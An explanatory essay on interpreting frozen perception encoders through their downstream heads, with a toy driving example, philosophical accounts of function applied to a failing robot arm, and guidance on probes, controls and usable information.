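# How to interpret a frozen perception encoder that acts only through downstream heads

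## What a frozen encoder is and why it has no behaviour of its own

A perception encoder is a neural network that turns an image or other sensor reading into vectors, which are lists of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of entries long. Driving systems, robots, medical-image classifiers and chatbots that accept pictures all contain one. A separate module, not the encoder, uses these vectors to produce the system's output, such as a steering command or an answer to a question.

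An encoder E maps an input x to a representation h = E(x), and a head g maps the representation to an output y = g(h). A head can be any module that takes h as input, from a single layer of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to a language model with billions of them. An encoder is frozen once its weights no longer change. Developers usually pretrain the encoder on a large, general collection of images, freeze it, and then train only the head on a specific task.

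People who rely on such an encoder want to know what it does, which parts of its output matter, and, when the system fails, whether the encoder caused the failure. They cannot answer any of these questions by studying E alone, because the system acts only through g.

### Why developers freeze encoders

The most obvious reason to freeze an encoder is to save compute. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes a fake-image detector made of one linear layer on top of DINOv3, a frozen encoder from Meta with seven billion parameters. The layer has 8,194 trainable parameters. Training it on 2,000 images took under five minutes on one graphics card and used about 300 times less compute than training CNNSpot, an older detector.

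Freezing also lets several tasks share a single pass of an image through the encoder. As *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) points out, this saves computation, which matters most on small devices. With the encoder frozen, the paper's heads for object detection and image segmentation beat specialised systems with fully fine-tuned networks.

Task data is also scarce, especially in robotics. In *The (Un)Surprising Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Control*, Parisi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) trained policies for simulated hands, arms and walking bodies from only 25 to 100 demonstrations per task. Every frozen pretrained encoder they tried did better than a vision module trained from scratch with the policy, even though the encoders had not been trained on images from those simulators. On these tasks, no policy using an off-the-shelf encoder matched policies given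 the simulator's exact description of the scene.

Freezing can also reduce accuracy. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026), a linear classifier on the frozen features of SuPreM, a pretrained encoder for scans, distinguished abnormal kidneys from normal ones with an AUC of at most 0.605 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Fine-tuning the encoder together with its head raised the AUC to 0.840, and the researchers decided against freezing. The comparison puts the frozen encoder at some disadvantage, because the classifier read only an average over each feature map and a richer head might have recovered more. Still, a gap that large is a reason not to assume that a general-purpose representation will be good enough.

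### Four kinds of head

The simplest head is a linear classifier, which multiplies h by a matrix of weights, y = Wh, adds a constant to each output and picks the class with the largest result. The fake-image detector is a linear classifier whose 8,194 numbers are two weights for each of 4,096 coordinates, plus two constants. Researchers who compare encoders favour such small heads. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) discards any heads and decoders used in pretraining, freezes the encoder and trains a light new head for each task. The finished system therefore doesn't include the module that gave the encoder its original training signal.

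A language model can also be a head. The encoder outputs a vector for each patch of the image, and a small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors, so the model can process patches and words in one sequence. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026), a benchmark for detecting spoofed faces, includes the vision encoder from one such system, in which a multi-layer projector connects the encoder to the language model Qwen3.

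A robot policy maps h to movements. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) freezes a video-trained encoder and trains two modules from scratch on its output, one to predict future representations and one to choose actions. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) freezes four public encoders, with 5 million to 93 million parameters, and places them inside robot models that also take instructions in words.

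Some planners search for actions instead of using a learned rule that maps h to an action. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), the user supplies an image of the goal. A predictor estimates the representation that would result from each candidate sequence of actions, and the planner favours the sequences whose predicted representation is closest to that of the goal image. The robot carries out the first action of the best plan and then plans again. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports this kind of planning on real robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found that search and replanning also contribute to success, so success alone does not show that the encoder is good.

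### A system small enough to check by hand

Consider a car whose encoder outputs only three features, each 0 or 1:

h = (a, b, c)

Feature a is 1 when the image contains an obstacle's shape, b is 1 when it contains an obstacle's shadow, and c is 1 when the obstacle is red and 0 when it is any other colour. Two heads read the vector h = (a, b, c). The planner brakes if a or b is 1, or equivalently if a + b is at least 1. The colour head only reports c. In the scene to be explained, a red obstacle stands in the road with its shadow beside it, so h = (1, 1, 1). The planner brakes and the colour head reports red.

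A planner that brakes for a shadow is plausible. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, examined DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and found that depth-estimation heads draw on a family of shadow features, as well as others for perspective lines and texture changes. Heads for classification and for segmentation relied on largely different features of the same encoder. Redundancy like that between a and b also occurs in trained networks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup components in language models that take over when another component fails, and compare the pair to an OR gate.

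The labels are unrealistic. The version of DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues studied outputs 261 vectors of 768 numbers for each image, about 200,000 numbers in all, and none of them is labelled.

### Why the encoder alone has no behaviour to explain

Most methods for explaining a network start from an output whose meaning the user already knows, such as the probability that a patient will die, and identify which parts of the input raised or lowered it. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, observe that an encoder has no such output, because the axes of its output space correspond to no quantity the user knows. They therefore add a function that turns the vector into a single number. For an image x, this number is the inner product of its representation with the representation of a varied copy, which measures how similar the two are. The standard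 methods can then explain this number, but the added function is in effect a small head that the researcher chose and that the deployed system need not contain.

A short piece of algebra shows how little the system's behaviour says about individual coordinates. Take any invertible matrix A, that is, any linear mixing of the coordinates that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace the encoder's output by h′ = Ah, and replace the head by one that first applies the inverse: g′(h′) = g(A⁻¹h′). Then for every input

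g′(h′) = g(A⁻¹Ah) = g(h) = y.

The new system produces the same output as the old one on every image, although the numbers the encoder passes to the head may all differ. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, states this result for linear heads, where the weights W become WA⁻¹. The argument also holds when the head is a language model or a planner, provided the new head is allowed to undo the mixing first.

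We can replace the toy car's coordinates a and b with u = a + b and v = a − b, and keep c. The change is reversible, since a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2. The scene (1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 0, 1). The planner now brakes when u is at least 1, which happens in exactly the same scenes as before. It uses two features, shape and shadow, in the old coordinates, but only u, the number of obstacle cues, in the new ones. The car's behaviour on the road is the same under both descriptions, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

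Cain also tried the substitution on trained networks. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the mixing left every prediction unchanged and changed the raw outputs by at most 0.000015. But the cosine similarity between pairs of representations, a common measure of how alike two inputs are to a network, changed by 0.13 on average. Typically, one or two of each image's ten nearest neighbours were also replaced, and the neighbours common to the old and new lists made up 72 per cent of all those on either list. A convolutional network for small photographs gave nearly the same overlap. An analyst who groups images by their distance in h is therefore measuring something that the head's decisions do not determine.

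*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a broad family of predictive models and given sufficiently diverse data, two models with identical predictions have representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. Under these conditions, a model's behaviour determines its representation only up to a matrix like A.

A frozen encoder's coordinates are fixed, nobody in practice multiplies them by A, and coordinates can matter to how a network computes and learns. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) randomly rotated the values inside a trained image classifier, froze the rotated layers and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell badly, by about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained. But they rotated the values before a nonlinear step, which treats each coordinate separately,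 so the rotation changed what that step computed. In the argument above, A acts on the encoder's finished output, and the head can undo it exactly. A coordinate of h may also have a stable relation to the input, as c has to red obstacles, but the behaviour of the whole system does not fix what that coordinate means.

Some quantities stay the same under the change of coordinates, and they involve both the encoder and the head. Suppose a linear head has weights w, and f is a direction in the representation. The head's response to a step along f is wf. The change of coordinates turns f into Af and w into wA⁻¹, so the response is still (wA⁻¹)(Af) = wf. It therefore makes much more sense to ask how much a feature matters to a particular head than how much it matters to the encoder.

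### Three questions and the tools for answering them

Researchers disagree about what should count as a component's function, but separating three questions clears up much of the confusion: what information is available in h, which of it a given head uses, and what caused a given failure. In the toy car, colour is available to the planner, but the planner doesn't use it. If the car fails to brake for an obstacle, the encoder may have output (0, 0, 1), in which case the planner had nothing to act on. Or it may have output (1, 1, 1), in which case the fault lies in the planner or its connection to the encoder.

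The answers can differ in real systems because engineers often build the parts to different standards. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the interfaces of traditional driving software as brittle, because a perception module may score well on detection measures that are only weakly related to planning.

Researchers usually test availability with a probe, a small model trained on h to predict a chosen property from labelled examples. If a probe on the toy encoder predicts colour correctly, colour can be read out of h. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a successful probe does not show that the network uses the property, or even that the property has any causal connection to the output.

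Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder proposes features without the researcher having to name a property in advance. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. Fel and colleagues used a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2, with eight active for each vector. Many sets of directions are compatible with the same behaviour, and the preference for few active features selects one of them. It is a further assumption that the encoder itself operates on these directions, and *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, asks researchers to state it openly because the dictionary might have found an arbitrary rotation of the true features.

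Ablation tests whether a head uses a feature. The researcher removes the feature's information by replacing its value with zero or with its average over a dataset, then runs the head again and measures the change in the head's output. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network.

Activation patching replaces a value with one recorded in another run. To patch colour in the toy car, a researcher would run the encoder on the same scene with a blue obstacle, save c, run the original scene, overwrite c with the saved value and see how each head's output changes. Because the two scenes differ only in colour, any change in the output is due to colour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some researchers also use the term for ablation, but it is useful to keep the two terms separate because a patched value comes from a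 real input, whereas ablation substitutes a constant such as zero or the average.

Attribution divides one output among the inputs, features or modules that led to it and gives each a score. Many methods use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a value changes slightly. Sharkey and colleagues caution that gradients give a first-order approximation, which is sometimes poor. Each score applies to a particular output, so a frozen encoder's scores always depend on which head produced that output.

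Tests of whole systems also differ in whether the system's output affects what it sees next. In an open-loop test of a driving planner, an evaluator feeds it recorded images and compares its proposed path with the path the human driver took. The next image is the same whatever the planner proposes. In a closed-loop test, the planner's output influences the vehicle's motion and the observations that follow (*CriticalScenes*, 2026). A small steering error then moves the camera, and the encoder receives an image that the recording never contained. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop errors often don't measure whether a system avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes. For the third question, about causes, the effect of each output on later images means that a failure on the road may begin several images before it becomes visible.

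## Deciding what counts as the encoder's function

Suppose a developer pretrains an encoder to match photographs with their captions. Captions rarely say where small objects are, so the encoder can discard their positions and still do well in training. A robot company then freezes the encoder and trains a robot arm's policy on its output. When the arm tries to pick up a bolt from a table, it reaches for the wrong spot. Did the encoder malfunction?

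In the simplest case, the encoder discards the bolt's position completely. Two images x₁ and x₂ that differ only in that position then have the same representation, E(x₁) = E(x₂), so every head g produces the same output for both, g(E(x₁)) = g(E(x₂)). If the bolt is equally likely to be in any of ten places, and one reach covers only one of them, no policy acting on that single image can succeed more than one time in ten on average, however large it is or however long it is trained.

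This explains why the arm missed, but it doesn't settle whether the encoder malfunctioned. A thing malfunctions only if it fails at one of its functions, and philosophers define function in several ways. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, thinks it is pointless to argue over which definition is correct and prefers to ask how clear and useful each is. An engineer with a failed robot can do the same. Four definitions apply fairly naturally to an encoder, and they lead to different conclusions about the bolt.

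### What pretraining selected for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright used this idea to define function. Roughly, X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, makes the "because" explicitly historical. On her definition, an item can get the function F in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that did F, and exist partly because they did, as a heart does. Or it may be the product of something that itself had the function of bringing about F and normally does so by making such items, as a tool gets its function from its maker's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Karen Neander's narrower definition for organs, in which an organ's function is whatever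 earlier organs of its type did that helped the animal's ancestors reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for it.

Pretraining is the closest thing an encoder has to natural selection. It repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the error on the training objective, so the final weights are there because they reduced that error. The parallel isn't exact, because pretraining modifies one network rather than choosing among competing copies. But some philosophers accept learning as a source of functions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Justin Garson would count a process as selection if it retains some items and not others, even without copying. On this view, the encoder's function is to match images with captions. The robot company used it for something else, but it can still match images with captions, so it didn't malfunction.

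The developer's intentions can lead to the opposite conclusion. If the developer built the encoder for robots and chose captions only as a cheap way to train it, then its function is to support a robot's actions, and it has been defective since the end of training. Millikan wants a definition of function that allows for such defects. For example, a can opener that can't open any cans is defective, but it is still a can opener.

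Even the training objective allows more than one description of the encoder's function. One analyst could say that pretraining selected the encoder for matching captions, and another that it selected the encoder for representing scenes, which would include the bolt's position. Millikan discusses a similar case from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Fruit flies that lived under heat stress for many generations developed thick skins, which would also have protected them from cold. She agrees with Sober that the function of the skins is insulation, because they protect against heat and cold in the same way, by preventing heat exchange. Her rule is to describe a function as generally as its explanation allows. For the encoder, this favours the narrower description, matching captions, because preserving the bolt's position did not help reduce the training error.

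The best-known counterexample to historical accounts is a molecule-for-molecule double of a person, assembled by chance. The double has no history, so on Millikan's definition its heart has no function, although it beats like any other. Similarly, if two developers with different objectives arrived at the same weights, their encoders would have different functions, even though any robot would behave the same with either one. Millikan replies that her theory describes what purposes are, much as chemistry describes what gold is, and that the double's heart is like fool's gold. In fact, nothing so complex has ever appeared without the right sort of history.

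This is a good defence of a theory of purpose, but it doesn't help anyone repair the robot. Millikan herself limits her definition to statements such as "the function of the heart is to pump blood", excluding ones such as "the rock functions as a paperweight".

### Features put to a new use

A caption-trained encoder inside a robot is more like the rock than the heart. Evolutionary biologists call the corresponding case "exaptation", a word Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed in 1982 for a trait that now serves a use natural selection did not originally favour it for. Feathers, for example, may first have kept animals warm and only later helped them fly. In a passage that Millikan quotes, Gould later described the usefulness of such traits as "based on cooptation of structures evolved in other contexts for other purposes".

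The shadow features that depth-estimation heads use in DINOv2 are exaptations, provided that pretraining did not favour them for their help with depth. In the robot, the caption-trained encoder may preserve the rough position of large objects as a by-product, and that information is also an exaptation if the policy uses it. The bolt's position is not an exaptation, because h contains no information about it for the policy to reuse.

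Millikan complains that the term "exaptation" has no clear limits. Every adaptation developed from some earlier structure if one looks far enough back, so on a loose reading every adaptation is an exaptation. She also points out that a trait with a new use has probably since been selected for that use. This can't happen in a frozen encoder, because its weights can no longer adapt to the planner or policy.

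But a company can still select among whole encoders. If the robot company tried ten of them and kept the one that let the arm pick up the most objects, then on Garson's broad notion of selection that encoder acquired the function of helping the arm pick things up, without any change to its weights. Its failure with the bolt could then count as a failure to perform its function. So an analyst who appeals to selection has to specify which selection process gave the encoder its function.

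### What the encoder contributes to the system

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, sets aside the question of why a part is there and asks how the system that contains it is able to do something. His model is an assembly line. The line can make its product because each worker or machine completes a simpler task and the tasks follow one another in the right order. Of all the things a worker can do, his function is the one that helps explain the line's capacity to make the product. If the line makes several products, he may have a different function for each. In general form the definition is:

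x functions as a φ in s, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, if and only if x can φ in s, and A gives an adequate and appropriate explanation of s's capacity to ψ that relies in part on x's capacity to φ.

Let s be a robot that plans towards a goal image, as in RoboJEPA, and let ψ be its capacity to bring about the scene in that image. The analysis A explains this capacity by the planner's search for actions whose predicted vectors lie close to the goal image's vector. The search works only if the distance between these vectors tends to shrink as the scene approaches the goal. So the encoder's function φ in this robot is to map images to vectors whose distance from the goal's vector reflects how much remains to be done. In a linear classifier, the same encoder has a different function, with the same weights, because there it must put images of different classes on different sides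 of a boundary.

A part can have a function in this sense without being necessary. Cummins rejects definitions that require necessity, and his counterexample is his own left kidney, which removes waste from his blood although the right one could do so alone. The toy car's planner has the same redundancy, because it brakes if it receives the obstacle's shape (a) or its shadow (b). In the scene (1, 1, 1), it still brakes if a researcher sets either a or b to 0, and stops braking only if both are 0. A researcher who tested the features one at a time and looked only for necessary ones would conclude that neither contributes to braking.

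A definition this permissive may make function trivial. The heart's beat helps explain how the circulatory system makes a throbbing noise, so making that noise might count as one of the heart's functions. Warming a room might likewise count as a function of an encoder, which helps explain how a computer does so. Cummins replies that such an analysis has little value when the parts do much the same kind of thing as the whole, and more when their capacities are simpler than the system's and different in type, so that their organisation explains much of what the system can do. He admits that this is a matter of degree. The planner easily meets this standard, since no part of it can reach a goal alone.

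Under this definition, a part must be able to do whatever its function is. This encoder cannot preserve the bolt's position, so preserving it was never the encoder's function in the robot, and the encoder did not malfunction. Millikan considers this kind of result a serious defect in the account. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but pumping is still its function, which is why we call it diseased. Under the same definition, clouds have the function of making rain in an analysis of the water cycle, although they have no purpose.

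Defenders of Cummins have replied in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some argue that biology doesn't need a notion of malfunction grounded in nature, while others define abnormal functioning as statistically atypical. The statistical definition works badly for frozen encoders, because every copy of the weights discards the bolt's position. The copy in this robot is therefore typical, and it looks atypical only when compared with other encoders the analyst has chosen. It seems better to avoid the word "malfunction" here. An engineer can fully explain the failure by saying that the robot lacked the capacity to pick up bolts because its encoder lacked a capacity the policy depended on.

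### What the head's success depends on

Millikan's "Biosemantics", also from 1989, is about the content of signals, or what they represent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, her theory holds that every signal has a producer and a consumer. The signal's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to succeed in the way that explains why consumers of its kind have survived. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when danger was nearby, so the splash represents danger, even if some splashes are false alarms. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies similar reasoning to monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call represents the circumstance in which the monkeys' response would be appropriate, which is the presence of a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively.

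In a robot or a car, the encoder is the producer, h is the signal and the head is the consumer. The toy encoder sets b to 1 when an obstacle's shadow is present. But if the planner learned to brake at b = 1 because obstacles were there, not because shadows are dangerous, then b represents an obstacle for the planner. For a head that estimates the direction of the light, the same b could represent something else.

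Whether h is false about the bolt's position now depends on how the policy learned. Suppose that in training the bolt always lay in the centre of the table, and the policy learned to reach for the centre whenever h had the value that goes with a bolt. Those reaches succeeded because the bolt was in the centre, so h has the content that there is a bolt in the centre. When the bolt lies near the edge, h is false. The encoder may still not be at fault, because Millikan notes that a thing can fail to perform its function without being abnormal itself, when the conditions that helped its predecessors are absent. If instead the bolt moved around in training and the arm hit it only by luck, no systematic match between h and the bolt's position explains any success, so h has no content about the position and can't be false about it.

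Millikan's theory doesn't perfectly fit a frozen encoder. It requires producer and consumer to be designed to cooperate, through natural selection or learning, but here only the head has learned to fit the encoder. One could accept the head's learning as sufficient, or count the company's choice of the encoder as the encoder's side of the design. The theory fits much better when developers train the encoder and head together.

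Neander objects to the kind of content the theory assigns. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. For Millikan, the signal in its brain represents food, because catching food is what made snapping useful. Neander points out that the frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion but not to nutritional value, and she argues that a scientific explanation of the frog's vision needs contents of that visible kind. The toy car gives some support to this objection. An analyst who labels b "obstacle" may overlook that the harmless shadow of a bridge might set b to 1 and make the car brake. Millikan replies that the property a signal represents can differ from the property that causes it. Otherwise, no animal could perceive anything as food, since nutritional value is invisible. It is useful for an analyst to record both properties, because the cause predicts when b will be 1 and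 the content in Millikan's sense predicts when braking will help.

### What a class of heads could do with the representation

On the dispositional account, an encoder's function is whatever heads of a stated class could do with h if someone trained them. Work on probes shows how to make this class precise. *Conditional probing* (2021), which studies language models, defines a probe family as a set of functions, one for each setting of the probe's parameters, that map a representation to probabilities for each label. Similarly, one can fix a class of heads G, such as all linear classifiers, and define the encoder's function as the set of tasks that at least one head in G can perform well enough using h. Researchers call the information such a class can extract "usable information".

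This account needs neither a history nor a finished system, so it suits a developer who offers an encoder before anyone has built a robot around it. It also separates what the encoder can do from what it is required to do. No head of any class can recover the bolt's position, so the encoder lacks that disposition, but this is a malfunction only if someone has set a requirement. If the developer's specification states that a linear head can locate any object more than a centimetre wide, and the bolt is wider than that, the encoder fails its specification, though whether it is then legally defective is a separate question.

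An account of the encoder's function that allows any head would be nearly empty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under the mild assumption that a language model always gives different sentences different vectors, its representations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentences do. Processing a sentence cannot add information about the property, and under this assumption it loses none. The same holds for an image encoder that never gives two different images the same vector. With no limit on the heads, all such encoders would have the same function, and a head could do just as much with the raw pixels.

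The paper concludes that researchers should use the best probe they can, without artificial constraints. That makes sense for estimating how much information there is. For a robot, though, the limited number of demonstrations and the limited computer on the arm are real constraints on which heads the company could train and run.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes criteria that draw on several of these ideas, and Yetman (2025) quotes them in *Representation in large language models*. Under these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property Z in a task if it carries information about Z, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input. The criteria also apply to a frozen encoder if we take h as the activations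 and include the head in the system.

To test for information, an analyst compares h with Z over many inputs. Yetman, whose own information condition is nearly the same as Harding's, measures it as mutual information, which for h and Z is

I(Z, h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z before one knows h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after. If every scene contains an obstacle and half of the obstacles are red, the uncertainty about redness is 1 bit. The toy encoder's colour feature c removes all of it, so h carries 1 bit about redness. For a real encoder, the analyst would use a probe to estimate this information.

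Testing whether a head uses information requires an intervention, either ablation or patching. Overwriting c doesn't affect the toy car's planner, but it makes the colour head output the wrong colour. So h represents redness for the colour head's task but not for the planner's, even though both heads receive the same vector.

Misrepresentation requires an input for which h has the value that normally goes with Z even though Z is absent. For example, a grey obstacle under red light might set c to 1, and the colour head would then output "red obstacle". If c represents reddish light, its value is correct in this scene. To call this misrepresentation, the analyst therefore needs an independent measurement of the obstacle's colour and a reason to think that c represents red obstacles rather than just reddish light.

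On Harding's criteria, the encoder does not represent the bolt's position. Across images in which the bolt can lie anywhere, h carries no information about its position, so the policy has none to use. The arm missed because this information was absent, not because the encoder misrepresented the position.

One of Yetman's two objections to the criteria is that they tie representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and it would be odd to say that it represents the streets only for one trip. For a frozen encoder, however, it seems safer to begin with one head and one task and make a broader claim after testing more, because "the encoder represents colour" sounds like a fact about every head, even if the analyst tested only one.

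The other objection concerns misrepresentation, which Harding makes a criterion because it should explain failure as correct representation explains success. Yetman points out that someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that shows only the highways correctly. Yetman therefore drops the criterion and instead requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to Z, and that the representation helps cause that behaviour. The map examples also matter for diagnosing robots, because a robot's success or failure doesn't show whether the encoder's output was correct.

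### What to declare before measuring

Millikan argues that no physical object determines by itself which system, in Cummins's sense, it is. A washing machine cleans clothes, but it also rattles the dishes in the cupboard and warms the room. Before explaining how it works, we have to specify which of these capacities we are explaining, the conditions under which the machine is running, and which inputs are allowed. For example, hot water from a bucket was a normal input for a washer in the 1920s but isn't for a modern one.

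An analyst of a frozen encoder has to make similar choices, starting with what counts as part of the system. If the arm also has a touch sensor and can feel its way to the bolt, the whole robot may succeed even though h contains nothing about the bolt's position. The analyst must also specify the head, either as one trained policy with its particular weights or as a class of policies that someone could train. The task matters too, because this encoder may be good enough for a head that only detects whether a table has a bolt, but not for one that guides the arm. To call a failure a malfunction, the analyst must also name the standard, such as the pretraining objective or the developer's specification.

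Changing the input distribution, meaning which inputs occur and how often, can change a result even when everything else stays the same. Suppose the encoder's output h is one vector for any image of the table with a bolt on it and another vector for any image without one. In the training images, half of the tables have a bolt in the centre and half have none. Over these images, h carries 1 bit about whether there is a bolt in the centre, and a probe would predict this from h without error. In the factory, every table has a bolt in one of ten places, so h is always the same and carries no information about whether the bolt is in the centre.

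## Testing what the encoder makes available: probes

Suppose the robot company is considering a second encoder, whose output does change when the bolt moves. It wants to know whether a policy could read the bolt's position from that output. An engineer can get a first answer by training a probe instead of a policy. The basic idea is simple, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, but the probe's score is hard to interpret. Researchers use probes to sort the errors of vision-language models and to guess which encoder will suit a robot, and a badly controlled probe can mislead them in both cases.

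### Choosing the property, the tokens and the probe

The engineer first chooses the property to test, here which of ten places the bolt is in, and collects images for which the answer is known. The engineer then chooses which vectors the probe will read. Many image encoders are transformers, which process an image in a series of layers. Each layer outputs a vector, called a token, for every patch of the image, and often one more, the CLS token, which can summarise the whole image. If the policy will receive the patch tokens of the last layer, the probe should receive them too, because a good score on an inner layer would be about vectors that the policy never receives.

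The engineer then divides the images into a training set and a test set. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the test set. Holding out whole recording sessions is safer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, takes a similar precaution by leaving entire types of scenario out of the probe's training.

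The probe may be a single linear layer or a small network with a hidden layer. The engineer should report the probe's size, how it combines the tokens and how many examples it was trained on, because these all affect the score. Only the score on the held-out images counts. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, but a probe can beat that without using the bolt's position, so the engineer also needs controls.

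### Controls

The easiest control is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and test it on the true labels. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports such a test with 1,000 image classes. Accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.20 per cent, close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. A much higher score would have revealed a fault in the test itself. But this control can't show what the real probe relied on. If the lighting happens to differ between the bolt's ten places, the probe may read the lighting instead of the bolt's position. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to both, so the control would still score near chance.

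Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a probe may learn the task by itself. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They then defined

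selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was hardly more accurate than the linear probe, and it could memorise almost any labelling of the words. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by a tenth of a point. For the bolt, the engineer could assign each table a random place from one to ten and use it as the label for every photograph of that table. This works only if the same tables appear in training and testing. If the engineer holds out whole tables, memorising tables can't help the control probe or the real one.

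Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer relied more on word identity.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that these control tasks don't look like natural language, since a word such as "love" must have the same label wherever it appears, and that the best model for them is a pure memoriser. A high control score shows that the probe could have memorised the real task's labels, but not that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels with the probe's help, so a probe scores worse when the labels are hard for it to learn. In one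 of its comparisons, which Truong (2026) quotes in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, accuracy on the real and control tasks was close, at 97.5 and 91.9 per cent, but the real labels took 85 kilobits and the control labels 470.

The engineer should also train a probe on something much simpler than the encoder's output, such as the image's average brightness. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests whether frozen video-language models encode that they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. A probe given only luminance, contrast and motion scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where chance is 0.5. Probes on the models' internal vectors did better, and even the weakest model beat its own baseline by 0.16. Without that baseline, a score of 0.62 from a model's internal vectors might have been taken as evidence that the model encodes this information,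 simply because it was above chance.

Subtracting the baseline's score can be unfair to an encoder that discards brightness but preserves something else about the bolt. *Conditional probing* solves this by giving the baseline B to both probes:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

The first probe receives the baseline B and the representation h, and the second receives B and a vector of zeros. The difference in their performance measures what h adds to B. With this method, the researchers found that part-of-speech information absent from the input layer of RoBERTa, another language model, remained available in much deeper layers than the ordinary comparison had suggested.

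A confounding variable such as lighting needs its own control. The engineer can compare only images with the same lighting, or shuffle the labels within each lighting condition so that a control probe trained on them can use the lighting but not the bolt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the shuffling method to test probes that predict whether patching a hidden state into a language model will rescue its answer. States from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. Control probes trained on labels shuffled within each position can still use that shortcut, but the real probes beat them in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

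Finally, the engineer should run the probe on an untrained copy of the encoder. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, passed points in a plane through a network with random weights. When the network had about 100 output features, a linear probe recovered the points almost perfectly, as well as it did from a trained network. This happens because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A head could use these features too, so the information is available, but not because of pretraining. Such a readout may also generalize poorly. Probes on random features did worse outside the range of their training data unless the network was large, which is a good reason to train a probe in one visual style and test it in another.

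### Usable information and the imagined head

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give a formula for usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message, which in Shannon's theory carries as much information as the decrypted text but is useless to someone who can't decrypt it.

Let V be a probe family, whose members are the allowed readers. For the best of them, the uncertainty that remains about a property Z is

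H_V(Z | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](Z)],

where f[h](Z) is the probability that f assigns to the true value, E is the average over the data and "inf" means the lowest value the family can reach. H_V(Z) is the same quantity for readers that receive no h. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h).

If V contains every possible reader, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

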